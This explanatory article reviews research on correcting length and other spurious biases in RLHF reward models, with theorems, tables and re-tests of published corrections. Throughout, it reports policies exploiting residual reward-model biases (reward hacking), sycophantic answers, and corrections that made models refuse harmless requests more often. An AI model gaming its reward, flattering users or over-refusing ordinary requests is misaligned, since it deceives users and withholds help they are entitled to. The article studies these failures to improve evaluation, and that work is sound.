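The definitions start from a list of measurable features, such as length, stated confidence and sycophancy. A feature is spurious on the audit distribution if it doesn't change the expected true reward given the prompt and the other listed features. A reward model's reliance on a feature is that feature's coefficient in a linear regression of the model's scores on all the listed features. A single-axis mitigation is any change that brings one of these coefficients closer to zero. The basic version subtracts the coefficient times the feature from the score,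 much like a length penalty. On the audit distribution, this sets the coefficient to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

To classify the result, one compares the ideal policy for the original reward with the ideal policy for the corrected one.

| True reward | Other spurious features keep their averages | Another spurious feature's average shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
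| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

These labels count a shift in either direction, so a length correction that improved answers and also made the policy less sycophantic would be a "contaminated" success, even though few developers would object to the drop in sycophancy.

### Why an audit can't tell these outcomes apart

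The main theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* is that no score computed on the audit distribution can distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every audited answer. The proof constructs cases that look identical in the audit but have different outcomes when a policy is optimized against the corrected reward.

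Suppose a reward model adds up length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard units, although only accuracy matters. On the audit distribution the three features are independent. The correction subtracts length and leaves confidence plus accuracy. In the reference policy's answers, however, length may be correlated with the other two. If the features follow the normal curve, the ideal policy shifts each feature's average by its covariance with the score, divided by $\beta$. Removing length from the score therefore changes the average of every other feature by

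$$-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{feature}, \text{length})}{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, four reference policies give four different outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
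| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit gives the same result in all four cases because the answers, scores and true rewards are the same. The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence in the two middle cases. Confidence then falls, which makes this an odd example of a policy increasing confidence instead of length. Reversing the sign, as in the table, proves the same theorem and fits the usual worry better. If hedges make answers longer, a length penalty will tend to remove them, making the answers more confident.

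The theorem depends on the audited answers differing from the reference policy's own. If the audited answers come from the reference policy, a developer who knows $\beta$ can weight each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, once with the original score and once with the corrected one, and estimate both columns of changes. This works poorly when the optimized policy concentrates on answers that the reference policy rarely produces. Still, the theorem is mainly an argument against auditing a reward model on answers from other sources, as standard benchmarks do.

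Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving $\beta$. Corrections often change this scale, and can increase it. Suppose the weights on length, confidence and accuracy are 0.5, 1 and 1, and length has a correlation of −0.6 with confidence and −0.4 with accuracy. Removing length then raises the variance of the scores from 1.25 to 2, so the policy moves further from the reference even though $\beta$ is the same.

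By a companion theorem, it is enough to measure the true reward and the averages of all the spurious features on the answers of both optimized policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those quantities define the outcomes. The theorem is useful as a checklist of what to measure, but a developer still has to find the true reward, which can't be determined from preference labels alone.

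### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues then tested a length penalty in training. The policy was the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five that Fein and colleagues had tested for bias. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response and trained four policies at each setting. To measure stated confidence, they had the policies answer questions from the TriviaQA benchmark and state the probability that each answer was right.

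| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalized training a success. The policies' stated confidence also became a less reliable sign of whether an answer was correct. The chance that a correct answer came with more stated confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%.

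The researchers classify this as harmful substitution. They argue that reward models tend to score confident answers higher than hedged ones, and that a length penalty removes hedges. That's plausible, but they did not test whether the reward model's scores pushed the policy towards confidence. Stated confidence also rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the growing gap between the two comes from the policy getting more answers wrong.

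The penalty did harm, but overcorrection would explain the results about as well as the policy exploiting a second bias would. The penalty had a fixed size that wasn't matched to the reward model's actual length bias, and this reward model already scored wordy correct solutions too low in Fein and colleagues' mathematics test. It's also doubtful that stated confidence is spurious by the paper's own definition, which requires the other listed features to screen it off. Stated confidence predicted correctness fairly well before the penalty.

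The size of the effect is uncertain too. At the strongest penalty, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 without a penalty. The experiment used one reward model, one set of training prompts and one policy that is tiny by current standards. Larger policies might lose less accuracy, or find other ways to raise their scores.

An independent experiment shows a policy exploiting the length bias that remains after a correction. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), researchers trained a policy on mathematics problems with a learned score that favored short solutions. They subtracted a length curve from the score at four strengths, from zero to full. The policy's answers became 35% shorter with no correction, 4% shorter and 13% longer at the two intermediate strengths, and 34% longer with the full correction. The paper treats both directions as exploitation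 because neither shorter nor longer answers are more correct.

The correction was incomplete, according to the same paper, because score still correlated with length afterward, at −0.26 among correct solutions and +0.22 among incorrect ones. These correlations partly cancel in an audit that pools both groups. But a policy that can't solve a problem still gets a higher score by writing more, which may be why optimizing against the fully corrected score made answers longer.

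In a test described in *Reward Bias Substitution*, Miao and colleagues found that a length penalty left a different bias in place. They applied the penalty to three policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the policies' win rates still fell late in training. The remaining problem was overly cautious refusals. The researchers showed this with examples but did not measure whether refusals were more common than without the penalty.

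### Published corrections under selection pressure

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two corrections that work on a finished reward model. Huang and colleagues' calibration subtracts the average score at each length, and Fein and colleagues' projection removes a direction from the model's internal representation. For each prompt, a small language model wrote 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The prompts were everyday requests (AlpacaEval) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). On AlpacaEval, calibration nearly eliminated the pooled correlation between score and length, but not the correlation within prompts. The table shows each reward model's within-prompt correlation before and after calibration, and how calibration affected the quality of the selected answers. A win rate below 50% means calibration made the selections worse.

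| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K correlation | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
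| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

After calibration, all four newer models favored shorter answers on everyday requests and longer ones on mathematics. Three of these eight preferences already existed and became stronger; the other five were new. This difference between everyday requests and mathematics probably comes from pooling prompts. Everyday requests that call for long answers may also get higher scores. Harder mathematics problems probably need longer solutions and get lower scores, so calibration rewards length on mathematics.

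The effect on quality was small and hard to predict. Only AllenAI-Llama-8B lost much accuracy on mathematics. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the best win rate on AlpacaEval, even though its correlation there moved furthest from zero. The within-prompt correlation is closer than the pooled one to what selection responds to, but it doesn't predict the outcome well either.

Projection did better overall, but three of the five researchers who ran these tests had helped develop it. They left calibration at its default strength, although Huang and colleagues provide a way to adjust it for prompts where their assumption fails. The test shows that a correction can pass a pooled audit and still make selection worse, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two methods.

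### What 30 studies measured

Lamparth and colleagues checked 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning against their definition of a successful correction. None reported all the evidence needed to show that a correction met it.

| Evidence on the trained or selected policy | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but not all other relevant biases were tracked | 12 |
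| The correction's effect on quality can't be determined | 13 |

Two of the five failures come from the researchers' own re-tests. The other 25 works haven't failed, and some of their methods may well work as claimed. The standard is strict because it requires true reward to rise without shifting any other spurious feature. With real data, "no shift" has to mean none beyond sampling error, and the more features a developer tracks, the more likely one will exceed that margin by chance.

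Still, the omissions are hard to defend. A length correction is quite likely to affect how confident the policy's answers are, yet none of the 30 works measured this. Crome, which edits answers to improve or degrade their quality, is one of the few methods evaluated on a behavior other than length. Best-of-N selection with Crome raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points compared with selection using the ordinary reward model.

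Some corrections also failed to carry over to new settings. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tried changing the preference data, the reward model, the scores and the KL penalty, and found nothing that worked in every setting. Balancing the WebGPT data by length changed the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. When another group re-implemented ODIN, which separates a length score from a quality score, the resulting policy won 28% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 31%. That group compared the policies at the same training step, when ODIN's answers were about a fifth shorter, whereas ODIN's designers compared answers of equal length.

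Wang, Donoway and Murfet found a side effect in the reward model itself when they reweighted its training pairs to make it less sensitive to style. Its accuracy on one set of easy safety comparisons fell by 44 percentage points. They traced the drop to training pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. Giving those pairs less weight had taught the model to prefer refusals even when the request was harmless.

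### Length and flattery

If flattering answers tend to be shorter, a length penalty could encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues looked for such a link in 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behavior were on average 125 characters shorter than answers that didn't, after controlling for the model and the post.

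The link between shorter answers and sycophancy depends on how sycophancy is measured. When the models also gave a one-word verdict, those that sided with the author had written answers only 15 characters shorter, a difference that could be due to chance. A language model judged which answers counted as endorsements, and its judgments matched the verdicts on just 72% of answers. The study is also observational, so it can't show that making answers shorter would make them more flattering. In the training experiment, where the penalty did make answers shorter, sycophancy showed no clear trend. Policies trained without a penalty abandoned 58% of their initially correct answers when the user pushed back, compared with 65% with the smaller penalty and 60% with the larger one.

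The study mentioned earlier, by contrast, linked flattery to longer answers, and policies that exploited one bias also showed more of the other. A length penalty might therefore increase flattery in one setting and reduce it in another, depending on how the reference policy's flattering answers differ from its honest ones.

### Testing a correction on the policy's own answers

*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing a corrected reward model with best-of-N selection or a short training run, using at least two reference policies of different origin. Developers should report the changes in correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, along with the spread of the scores before and after the correction. If quality falls, they should try weaker versions of the correction. An improvement at half strength suggests the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction has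 probably removed something useful, such as the part of length that indicates whether a recipe is missing a step.

Such a test covers only the features on the developer's list. Liu and colleagues point out that many existing corrections also depend on features chosen in advance. A policy could start inventing quotations or supporting details, and a test that tracks length, confidence and sycophancy might not detect it. Tools that automatically search for a reward model's biases can suggest features to add, but the developer still has to check whether the policy exploits them.

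Averages can also hide a change in confidence. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right, and it states 90% confidence in those and 50% in the others, for an average of 70%. If optimization leads it to state 70% every time, the average stays the same, but its confidence no longer helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A developer should therefore measure confidence separately for right and wrong answers, just as agreement should be measured separately for users who are right and users who are wrong.
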